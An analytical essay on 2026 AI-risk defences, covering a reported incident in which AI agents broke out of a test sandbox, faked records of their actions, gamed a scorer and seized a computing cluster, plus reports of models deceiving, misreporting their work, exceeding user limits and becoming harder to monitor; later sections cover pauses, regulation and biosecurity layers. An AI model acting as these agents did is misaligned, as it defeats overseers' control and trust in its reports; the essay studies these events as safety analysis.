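Disclosures since October are harder to interpret. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, from November, notes another weekly rise in cyber incidents, but most came with assurances that no attack had taken place. Explanations included AI overloading a system or a hurried repair crashing it. If those explanations are true, the incidents show that AI can disrupt services without any agent breaking out of a test.

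### A rehearsal for takeover, or bad engineering

Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, gave three lectures on AI takeover in November. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. According to the introduction by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Christiano thinks the incident followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, but without two escalations: the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome, and they had no ambition to take over completely.

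The resemblance is real, since the agents found allies, pooled their discoveries and collected credentials and computers. At least 96 of them faked entries in the records of their own actions, though only in small trials. By 19 July, agents from another internal model had used material the earlier ones left behind to regain administrator access to the software server, and then took control of a cluster at OpenAI. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* reports an interview in which Christiano himself called the harms so far "very small-scale", but said that similar behaviour in very powerful systems might do irreversible harm. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra says the incident may be "the clearest warning shot we ever get".

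Sceptics blame the incident mostly on poor engineering. Two writers in Breakthrough Journal, who say they have no special knowledge of AI, argue that training had rewarded the models for undetected cheating. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing budgets, switched off its standard safeguards and put them in a poorly secured sandbox. The writers find no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. They compare tests like OpenAI's to flights of prototype aircraft, which engineers push to extremes to learn where they fail.

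Most of this is accurate, and OpenAI's report supports it. The report describes a training task in which an agent copied the hidden answer and received a reward for it, and shows that agents probed forbidden parts of their surroundings more often as training went on. But Christiano would agree with that part, since he also thinks that training produces models that seek high scores and cheat to get them. The sceptics' explanation of how the agents came to behave this way doesn't show that more capable agents would behave better. An incident can involve both poor security and misalignment, and OpenAI itself calls the agents' behaviour misaligned.

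If the sceptics are right, incidents like this should become rare once developers repair their sandboxes, remove impossible tasks and keep safeguards on, even as the models improve. Christiano's view implies instead that agents will find new ways out as they become more capable, and that penalties for cheating will sometimes teach them to hide it better. A year without incidents would not settle the disagreement, because Christiano also expects better grading to help for the next few generations of models (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

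Evidence about how agents treat people would be more telling. In July the agents aimed their deception at the automated scorer, and OpenAI found little sign that they were trying to thwart human reviewers. When Hugging Face cut them off, one agent took the error message to mean that the service was overloaded and decided to wait, which is far from fighting for control. If agents hid their work from human reviewers, or copied themselves elsewhere to avoid a shutdown, that would be the first of Christiano's missing escalations. It would be good evidence for the sceptics if agents kept to their limits when they had a real opportunity to cheat and no reason to suspect a test.

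Investigators could also test directly whether the same models would do something worse under other circumstances. METR had proposed in July that investigations of serious incidents include this question, but it was outside the scope METR agreed with OpenAI. The investigators also couldn't run the research model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the attack.

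## Alignment, control and restraint at the AI companies in 2026

An AI that never tries to do harm won't use any route of attack, including those that nobody has listed. If OpenAI's agents had reported in July that their tasks were impossible, the holes in the sandbox wouldn't have mattered, and nobody would have needed to guess that an agent might look for a scorer at Hugging Face. Defenders also don't have to predict the route if companies keep a capable AI away from the means of acting (control) or don't build it (restraint).

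Root-cause defence has to succeed in every system capable enough to cause a catastrophe. If there are ten such systems, and each independently has a 95% chance of being aligned, the chance that all ten are aligned is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. Developers train their models in similar ways, so failures would probably be correlated. Correlation makes it more likely that all ten are aligned, but also more likely that several fail together, leaving fewer aligned systems to help people stop the misaligned ones.

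A developer also needs to know whether it has succeeded. Suppose that one model in five is misaligned, that every aligned model passes an audit, and that a misaligned model passes with probability $q$. The chance that a model is misaligned even though it passed is then

$$\frac{0.2q}{0.2q+0.8}$$

If auditors catch nine misaligned models in ten, $q$ is 0.1 and the chance that a model that passes the audit is misaligned is about 2%. If models recognise the audit and behave well during it, so that auditors catch only two in ten, the chance is about 17%, barely below the 20% they started with. Auditors also can't give a model a real opportunity to take over the world, so they have to infer what it would do from situations where less is at stake.

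### What the tests found

OpenAI planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also carried on with tasks without asking the user's permission and used external tools when that was unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

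Part of the difficulty was a trade-off between persistence and restraint. OpenAI had been trying to reduce what it calls "model laziness", a habit of stopping short when a task gets hard. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved at this but got worse at staying within the limits that users set. Customers want agents that push through obstacles, and a user's limits are one kind of obstacle. One of the two models in the July break-in had also been trained for persistence.

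OpenAI's tests revealed the fault before customers got the model. But a decision about release protects only people outside the company. OpenAI had already built GPT-6.1 Astra and run it internally, and it kept the underlying model for further work. Less than two months later it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz calls "pretty misaligned".

Anthropic investigated why its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. In September it admitted that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It could not identify a single root cause, but it found that biased reasoning had become less common across its production models, and it suspects that newer training environments are the reason.

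Anthropic has since added a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise that the model can't solve without going outside the permitted scope. This is a sensible addition, but it covers the kind of failure that had just happened. Developers can align an AI without listing the possible routes of attack, but to audit it they need a list of situations in which a misaligned model would reveal its misalignment, and that list can also have gaps.

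Attempts to fix misalignment had more encouraging results. In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which its AI, Claude, worked as an automated alignment researcher. Claude had to reduce ten common failures, including deception, *sycophancy* (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). For each failure, it devised changes to *post-training*, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text, then tested the results and tried again.

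Claude found a fix for all ten that improved the target benchmark without making the model less capable. The best methods also worked on alignment benchmarks that the experimenters had withheld, and in Petri, an open-source tool that simulates long conversations with hostile users. They still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones Claude had used.

For deception, Claude's methods closed 85% of the safety gap, compared with 20% for human researchers' methods. Anthropic defines the gap in its technical write-up as the difference between the model's original score and a perfect one. A model that started at 40 out of 100 would therefore reach 91 with Claude's methods and 52 with the humans'. Anthropic describes the human methods as ideas from experienced researchers, so some of the difference may come from how many attempts Claude had at improving its own methods.

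This is good evidence that AI can speed up work on failures that people already know how to measure, but much weaker evidence that it can do the same for failures that nobody has a benchmark for. A factor of 4.7 in size is also small compared with the difference between current models and a superintelligence, and closing 85% of a gap leaves some deception in place.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) defines *scalable oversight* as the problem of supervising a model smarter than its supervisors. Researchers can study a version of this problem today by training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one, which stands in for the human. In April, Anthropic reported that its agents had done better than human researchers at finding ways to train models like this. People can check the answer in these experiments because they understand the task. With a real superintelligence,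 they might not understand it, and they would also be relying on AI agents to do the research when the agents' own alignment was in question.

Auditing a model on its own may not tell a developer much about how it acts with other agents. In another 2026 study, Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. This is unsurprising after July, when hundreds of agents talked one another into a break-in. The finding adds teams of agents to the situations auditors need to test.

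Models write out their reasoning before they act, which currently helps auditors and security teams a lot. OpenAI's claim that it would now catch a break-in like July's a day early depends on reading that reasoning. But OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its September flagship, is harder to monitor. If that continues with later models, one of the best sources of evidence about alignment will get worse as the models become more dangerous.

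OpenAI has proposed that developers prepare a *safety case* before large training runs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. The developer bears the burden of proof and has to explain why the system is safe, instead of reporting that no test found a problem.

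Before training, though, there is no system to examine, so the argument has to rest on how similar models behaved and on the developer's plans for containing the new model and deciding when to stop the run. It will be weakest where the new model differs most from its predecessors. The argument also covers only "a given context", and whoever describes that context can get it wrong. In July, for example, OpenAI would have wrongly described its sandbox as closed.

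### Control and the channels an AI can act through

Developers use control measures in case alignment has failed. They still have to foresee which channels an AI could use, but not which route an attack would take. A channel is any way for an AI's output to affect the world, such as a network connection, a software tool, the code it writes or a person who reads its answers. An AI might use the same network connection to order pathogen samples, attack a bank or bribe an official, so a developer who closes that connection blocks all three uses. Channels are easier to list than routes because the developer set up most of them.

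Developers still overlook some gaps in their security. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run that was supposed to be offline got through a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. Nothing terrible happened, but the same delay could be disastrous with a more capable agent that had worse intentions.

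Other channels have to stay open for the AI to be useful. Claude now writes more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's systems. Anthropic can review that code, but there would be little point in having Claude write it if Anthropic refused to run any of it.

As AI becomes more capable, there is also less reason to be confident that control will hold. Evidence for control comes mostly from people trying and failing to defeat the safeguards, which is strong evidence only if they are better at it than the AI. Reviewing the AI's work gets harder too. Christiano told BetaKit and other media in October that he expects people will soon find large parts of AI development "extremely hard" to follow and will need AI to check other AI. A checker produced by the same training might share the faults it is supposed to find.

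Control is therefore most useful with misaligned systems near human level. If it holds for a while, people can use those systems for alignment research, which is roughly what Anthropic did in the August study. Nobody has shown that control would hold a superintelligence, and the argument from chess is a reason to expect it wouldn't, at least while the AI has enough channels to be useful.

### Pauses and speed limits

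Restraint is the oldest of the companies' promises. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in an early comparison of three companies' policies, found that all three set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic weakened its own commitment in February 2026. Under the revised policy, it no longer promises to pause over inadequate safeguards if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

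The companies then paused several times anyway, mostly after incidents. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe the pauses in August, and later ones followed:

| When | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Deployment-focused reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on its latest models | Two weeks |
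| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | Until it had further safeguards |
| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| November | Anthropic | *Pretraining* of its next model, the first and largest stage of training | At least six weeks, to January |
| November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it is better at flagging misuse |

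In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, publicly argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that AI has started to speed up the building of the next AI, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He also thinks a swarm as misaligned as the one in July, but more capable, could cause catastrophic damage. He worries that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers.

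When people called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense, because the models at the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could learn little from them about the dangers. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if people spent it on alignment.

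The essay links its goal to an open letter, also called *Pacing the Frontier*, and proposes three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step, and OpenAI followed. He said that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress.

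Later that month six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The title of the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) accurately describes this as self-policing.

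Amodei asked for legislation in a second essay on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists the main proposals, including risk assessments before training, independent tests with government power to block a model, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further. The most unusual proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successors. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exemption for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

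Some invented numbers show why a waiting period would matter. Suppose the next generation of AI takes six months to build, and each generation then helps to build the one after it in half the time. The build times are 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and their sum never reaches twelve months, however many generations there are. Ten generations would fit into a year. With a wait of $w$ months after each, the first $n$ generations take

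$$12\left(1-\frac{1}{2^n}\right)+nw$$

months. A 90-day wait adds about 30 months for ten generations, and a 14-day wait adds under five. The wait therefore does most when everything else is going fastest. It puts no limit on how much more capable each generation is than the last, so people could get their 90 days with a model that is already too dangerous to study.

The six-week delay is harder to assess. Amodei calls it "very substantial", since leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over Chinese models, which is a real sacrifice for a company. But it contributes little to safety compared with the year or two that he said would greatly reduce the risk. He also said that no safety incident had triggered the delay, and that Anthropic would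 extend it if it wasn't satisfied by January.

Other releases continued. Anthropic released two frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier in November (Actualno, *Страх от загуба на контрол*, 2026). Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. So far restraint has changed when some models came out, but it has not obviously slowed the industry.

Critics disagree about whether the problem is too little restraint or the wrong people in charge of it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and objects to letting the industry police itself. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, worries about the regulator. He says Amodei has no plan for aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch, and that rules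 suited to companies with many lawyers would let the incumbents shut out newcomers.

Both have a point, but Le Pogam's is weaker against rules that apply only to the few companies training the most capable models, because newcomers who can't afford lawyers generally can't afford to train such models either.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the proposals but doubts that they would constrain the companies much. The embedded evaluators haven't received full employee-like access, because the companies have trade secrets to protect. He also expects that a company could game its risk report if it wanted to. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Anthropic would find that out. This complaint is fair, because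 Anthropic failed to detect severe misalignment before the summer's incidents.

President Trump's opposition is an obstacle to binding rules. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives after the November elections. A bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, which is probably within reach because many Republicans want rules too. But overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so 11 senators and up to 40 representatives from other parties would have to join the Democrats. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further and ban superintelligence permanently.

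### Christiano's case for slowing down now

Christiano's November lectures are the fullest recent argument that the companies are moving too fast. Christiano thinks there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would put the chance of takeover at "something like a coin flip". He hopes the real figure is much lower, because he doesn't expect development to go that way, but he still calls the risk exceptionally high under realistic policies. He warns that nobody has a quantitative model or comparable past events from which to derive such a number. The estimate is his own judgment, and other well-informed people reject it.

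Christiano's track record makes his judgment more interesting. He helped to invent *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and made modern chatbots possible. For years he believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thinks the dangers Christiano describes now are close to those he would have described in 2016, and that only the timing has changed.

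The first lecture argues that current fixes for misalignment are promising but partial. Christiano expects training from human feedback to break down at some point because it is extremely difficult to scale. His own organisation, the Alignment Research Center, is working on an alternative, and he puts its chance of success closer to 10% than 50%. In his interview with Patel, he says no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence.

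If three approaches each had an even chance of working and their failures were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be seven in eight. But they might well all fail for the same reason, such as models learning to fool whoever or whatever grades them. Developers would also have to know which approach had worked before they relied on it. Christiano's main hope is that AI will find the answer while it is improving itself. Anthropic's August study gives that hope some support, but the evidence is weaker because people could check the results against benchmarks they already had.

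Christiano argues that developers who carry on for now won't be able to slow down when their systems become dangerous. If a company built a very powerful AI and held it back for safety, somebody could steal its *weights*, the numbers that training produces, which amount to a copy of the model. China might then have the same system, and the company could no longer hold back even if it saw its models going wrong. He also doubts that companies' risk assessment is mature enough to notice such problems. So he would pause improvements to the algorithms until developers can protect their weights and research secrets.

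The third lecture covers what governments and companies should do, including transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination. Christiano wants to slow down now largely to put in place the security and governance needed to slow down further later. He does not consider waiting for progress to slow by itself a plan, since he sees no evidence that it will within four years, as BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports.

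His argument about theft seems right to me as far as it goes, and it doesn't depend on the odds of takeover being a coin flip. Someone who put the risk at 5% would still want the option of stopping, and a company doesn't really have that option if its model can be stolen at any moment. The pause itself is harder to justify to a sceptic, because a developer that pauses alone loses ground to the others while it repairs its security.

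### What root-cause defence leaves open

The careful companies' precautions can all fail because of one careless company. Mowshowitz names xAI and Meta as companies that could game a risk report if they chose to. A thief is more dangerous than a careless developer because he gets a capable model without the staff, monitoring or restrictions that surrounded it, and can retrain it for his own purposes. Wiblin considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights from American companies.

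Nobody has to steal an open-weight model, because anyone can download it. The developer's control ends on the day of release, since it can withdraw the model from its own website but can't recall the copies people have downloaded. Restraint by the leading companies delays the point when open models reach a dangerous level, perhaps by a useful amount, but open models eventually gain every capability that others can copy.

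Alignment also leaves open whose intentions the AI follows, and an AI perfectly aligned with its maker gives no protection against the maker. In an interview with Shapira (2026), Stephen Casper, who recently finished a doctorate in computer science at MIT, suggests that people may lack the ability to govern AI well more than they lack nearly foolproof technical tools. Carlsmith (2025) discusses the technical part of the problem in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, but calls the other parts crucially important.

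A more basic objection is that restraint could do damage if the fears behind it are mistaken. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay, compares AI to electricity and the internet and predicts that its economic and social effects will take decades. It describes AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic measures, and calls the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. It argues that policymakers should rely on resilience, and that drastic interventions to prevent a loss of control would make things much worse if AI turned out to be normal.

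The events of 2026 count against part of the essay's argument. AI organised break-ins, which tools don't usually do, and it is now measurably speeding up AI research. But the essay distinguishes progress in AI methods from society's adoption of AI, and faster progress in methods doesn't refute a claim about slow adoption. Its case for resilience also holds if its forecast is wrong, because a society that can absorb shocks is better off whether or not every developer gets alignment right, at least in catastrophes that leave people in charge.

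Restraint and resilience compete more for political attention than for money or staff, so there is little reason to choose only one. When root-cause defence fails because a person misuses a model, defenders face a more familiar threat, because a terrorist with a retrained open-weight model still needs materials, equipment and time. Defenders know a good deal about which materials are needed.

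## Defence against engineered pandemics

Scenarios of AI catastrophe name an engineered pathogen more often than any other route, and planners have thought about defending against it for decades. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports a warning from RAND that no single safeguard can stop someone from trying to develop biological weapons with AI. Defenders therefore rely on several layers, which differ in how much anyone has to know about the pathogen:

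| Layer | What it does | What defenders have to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Keeps dangerous genetic material from an attacker | A dangerous sequence or a suspicious customer |
| Sequencing wastewater and other samples | Gives early warning of an outbreak | An unfamiliar sequence that is spreading |
| Protective equipment | Stops the wearer from breathing in particles | That an outbreak has started |
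| Cleaner indoor air | Removes or inactivates airborne pathogens | Nothing |
| Vaccines and drugs | Prevent or treat infection | The pathogen, or at least its family |

### Screening DNA orders

Screening software compares each DNA order with a database of known pathogens and toxins. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the US think tank IFP, argues that these orders are the best place to stop an attacker. IFP and its partners considered more than 200 other places, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising. Almost anyone engineering a pandemic pathogen needs synthetic DNA, and their order is evidence of what they want to make. Only about 200 companies sell gene-length DNA. A third of them are in China, a quarter in the United States and 11% in the European Union, so a few governments could cover most of the market.

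Comparing sequences is cheap because free software can do it. Checking customers costs more, but a study that IFP cites found that AI could cut the cost from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer. IFP also cites an estimate that mandatory screening in Britain would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent, a net gain of £150 million a year over 20 years. The estimate depends on how many pandemics screening would prevent, which is largely guesswork, since nobody is known to have built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA.

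IFP wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose an attacker picks a supplier at random, 80% of suppliers screen, and 90% of those recognise the order. The chance of catching it is $0.8\times0.9$, or 72%. If only 20% screen, the chance is 18%. But an attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen can order from one of them, and the chance is then zero in both cases.

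IFP therefore wants to keep attackers uncertain. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden transmitter that let American police track stolen cars. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had one, and car theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2% did. The comparison somewhat overstates how well screening would deter attackers, because car thieves steal repeatedly, so even a small risk per theft adds up, whereas a terrorist might need to succeed only once. In IFP's own model of attackers' behaviour, patchy screening achieves almost nothing, and the benefit rises quickly only once 50–60% of suppliers take part.

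On 5 November 2026 the White House made DNA synthesis screening a condition of federal life-science funding. Grantees will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main requirements. Suppliers must check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will verify the screening software and test it for weaknesses. Benchtop machines must refuse any job that verified software hasn't authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose eligibility for federal funding for up to five years.

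The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and it takes full effect only in October 2027. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting in Science, says it also leaves out benchtop machines that laboratories already own. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will get the money to carry out its role. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that scientists can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. The policy also conflicts with IFP's advice. In June, IFP warned against publishing lists of suppliers that screen, because attackers would avoid those suppliers, but funded researchers now need something like such a list to know where they may buy.

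The effects may reach beyond the United States. IFP spoke to a German supplier that adopted better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) thinks access to the American market could spread screening this way without a treaty.

Even universal DNA screening would work only if screeners recognised dangerous sequences. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, in The Scientist, warns that current systems become less reliable when AI redesigns a sequence but keeps its harmful function. Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA screening, shares this concern. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, its staff members Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) write that, because of AI agents, many current procedures may be inadequate unless improved. They are optimistic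 about better software but say they would give screening a lower priority if it became too weak.

### Detecting an outbreak early

A standard wastewater test detects a particular genetic sequence and misses any pathogen that lacks it. *Metagenomic sequencing* reads a sample of all the genetic material in the water, including material nobody has seen before. *Deterrence by Resilience*, an August 2026 report led by Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall at Harvard's Belfer Center, recommends a nationwide system that uses this method, with legal requirements for coverage and speed. It proposes paying for the system through a multiyear trust fund that releases emergency money automatically.

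A new pathogen is hard to detect in sewage because it makes up very little of the genetic material there. If one genetic fragment in 100 million comes from the pathogen, a machine that reads ten million fragments will probably miss it, while one that reads a billion will find about ten of its fragments. Wastewater also contains many harmless microbes that nobody has catalogued, so an unfamiliar sequence isn't alarming in itself. Analysts may have to watch it become more common over several samples before they can raise the alarm. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* reports that a start-up, Radical Numerics, says its AI model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens. If independent tests confirm this, the model could help analysts raise the alarm sooner.

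Early warning is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every five days, a warning that comes 15 days earlier lets officials respond when there are an eighth as many cases. This only helps if they act on the warning, and OpenAI staff let the test continue after June's alert.

### Protective equipment and cleaner air

Respirators and filters stop particles whatever pathogen they carry. An N95 respirator, the usual American standard, has to stop at least 95% of particles in a certification test, though some air leaks around the edges when a person wears it. The bigger problem is getting respirators to people in time. The Belfer Center recommends investing in the capacity to deploy equipment rapidly. Against a fast outbreak, a stock already in hospitals and power stations would probably help more than a factory that could start production next month.

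Cleaner indoor air protects people who don't know they are in danger. In a well-mixed room, the concentration of infectious particles settles at roughly

$$C=\frac{G}{\lambda V}$$

where $G$ is the rate at which infected people breathe them out, $V$ is the volume of the room, and $\lambda$ is the number of roomfuls of air that ventilation, filters and lamps together replace or clean each hour. Raising $\lambda$ from two to eight cuts the concentration to a quarter. The amount of air passing through a filter therefore matters more than its last few per cent of efficiency. A high-efficiency (HEPA) filter catches at least 99.97% of the test particles, but a filter that catches 90% and handles twice as much air cleans the room nearly twice as fast.

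*Far-ultraviolet light*, with a wavelength of about 222 nanometres, inactivates viruses and bacteria in the air but barely penetrates living skin. Lamps that emit it could therefore run while people are in the room, which conventional germicidal lamps can do only with shielding. Far-ultraviolet lamps work well in test chambers, but their performance in ordinary buildings is less certain. They also produce some ozone, a pollutant.

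Clean air gives less protection at close range, and none against a pathogen that spreads through food, water or insects. Owners would also have to fit the equipment in a huge number of buildings before an outbreak. But filters and lamps should also reduce ordinary respiratory infections, which would recoup some of their cost even without an attack.

### Vaccines and drugs

Vaccine makers need to know what they are vaccinating against, but they can do some of the work beforehand by developing prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses and adapting one when a new member appears. The Belfer Center recommends developing these prototypes, along with a reserve of private laboratories and factories that the government could call on in an emergency. It models the reserve on an arrangement in which airlines lend aircraft to the military. The British government has put £100 million into an AI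 Biosecurity Lab meant to speed up new medicines and vaccines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for similar American investment in AI for diagnostics and countermeasures.

Speed matters even more for vaccines than for detection. The first Covid-19 vaccines were approved about eleven months after the virus's genome was published. According to IFP, low-income countries then waited more than two years for adequate coverage, even though the roll-out was the fastest in history.

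Suppose the next vaccine takes only 100 days and an outbreak starts with one case. If cases double every five days, there will be about a million cases after 20 doublings, before anyone gets a dose. If respirators and clean air lengthen the doubling time to ten days, there will be only ten doublings and about a thousand cases. Measures that work on any pathogen can therefore keep an outbreak small enough for a vaccine to arrive in time, even if they never stop it by themselves.

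### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves, but life uses only one of the two. *Mirror bacteria* would consist of the opposite forms. Nobody has made them. According to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), an international group of scientists warned in Science in December 2024 that mirror bacteria might evade immune systems and cause disease in people, animals and plants. If they got out, they might also invade ecosystems. A 299-page technical report accompanied the warning. According to AAI (2025), an association of immunologists, the group asked funders to commit to not supporting mirror life and scientists to pause their research on it.

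This case is useful because the warning came so late. The EU, the United States and China had all funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019, according to BBC Science Focus. The researchers meant no harm. *Biological risk from the mirror world* explains that most scientists who had considered the question thought mirror life would be harmless because it would hardly interact with ordinary life. Many who had been working towards it changed their minds after a more thorough discussion and signed the warning.

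Several of the usual defences would probably have failed against mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, which is why the scientists feared these bacteria would evade them, and many antibiotics also depend on shape. Databases of known pathogens contain no mirror organisms, so screening orders against them would have found no match. Ordinary sequencing relies on natural enzymes that generally can't copy mirror-image DNA, so even a system designed to find any pathogen could have missed them. Respirators and filters would still have worked, because they act on particle size, but they can't protect forests or wheat fields. Ultraviolet light should damage mirror DNA as it does ordinary DNA.

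The response since 2024 has been mostly voluntary. Scientists at a 2025 conference signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, while Britain's research funder added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* quotes Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, who is disappointed that no moratorium followed immediately.

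People also disagree about where research should stop. Mirror-image molecules on their own are much less worrying than organisms that reproduce, but some scientists would ban mirror ribosomes, the machinery that would make mirror proteins, according to WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments as a medium-term step. Some of the scientists behind the warning argue in Think Global Health that self-restraint won't be enough, because a determined attacker would be hard to stop once the technology became feasible.

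Experts estimate that mirror life is 10 to 30 years away, so people found this route before anyone could use it. But well-informed people had known about mirror life for years and misjudged its danger. Defenders can overlook a route because everyone has dismissed it, not only because nobody has imagined it. An AI could notice such a mistake without being superintelligent, just by checking an assumption that people had stopped checking.

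### How much AI helps a novice

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains that biological attacks by people are rare because most people don't want to commit them, and those who do seldom have the expertise and resources. The worry is that AI could supply the expertise.

Novices using AI have already outscored experts on a written virology test. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 difficult questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, novices using AI scored 28%, and recent models working alone scored 55–61%. The novices' result comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which gave its written and multiple-choice questions to only ten people, from fields such as English and philosophy. They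 scored much lower than the models do alone, so novices seem to get much less from the models than the models can provide.

Most of the advantage disappeared in the laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model the laboratory work of producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use the best AI models of mid-2025 with their biological safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

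So AI did not turn novices into virologists, but nine successes were too few to measure its effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from a quarter of the control group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. There were also signs of a smaller benefit. On 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more of the people with AI got through. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated a 1.4-fold improvement, though that interval also includes no effect. Participants with AI came to think less of its help over the weeks, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

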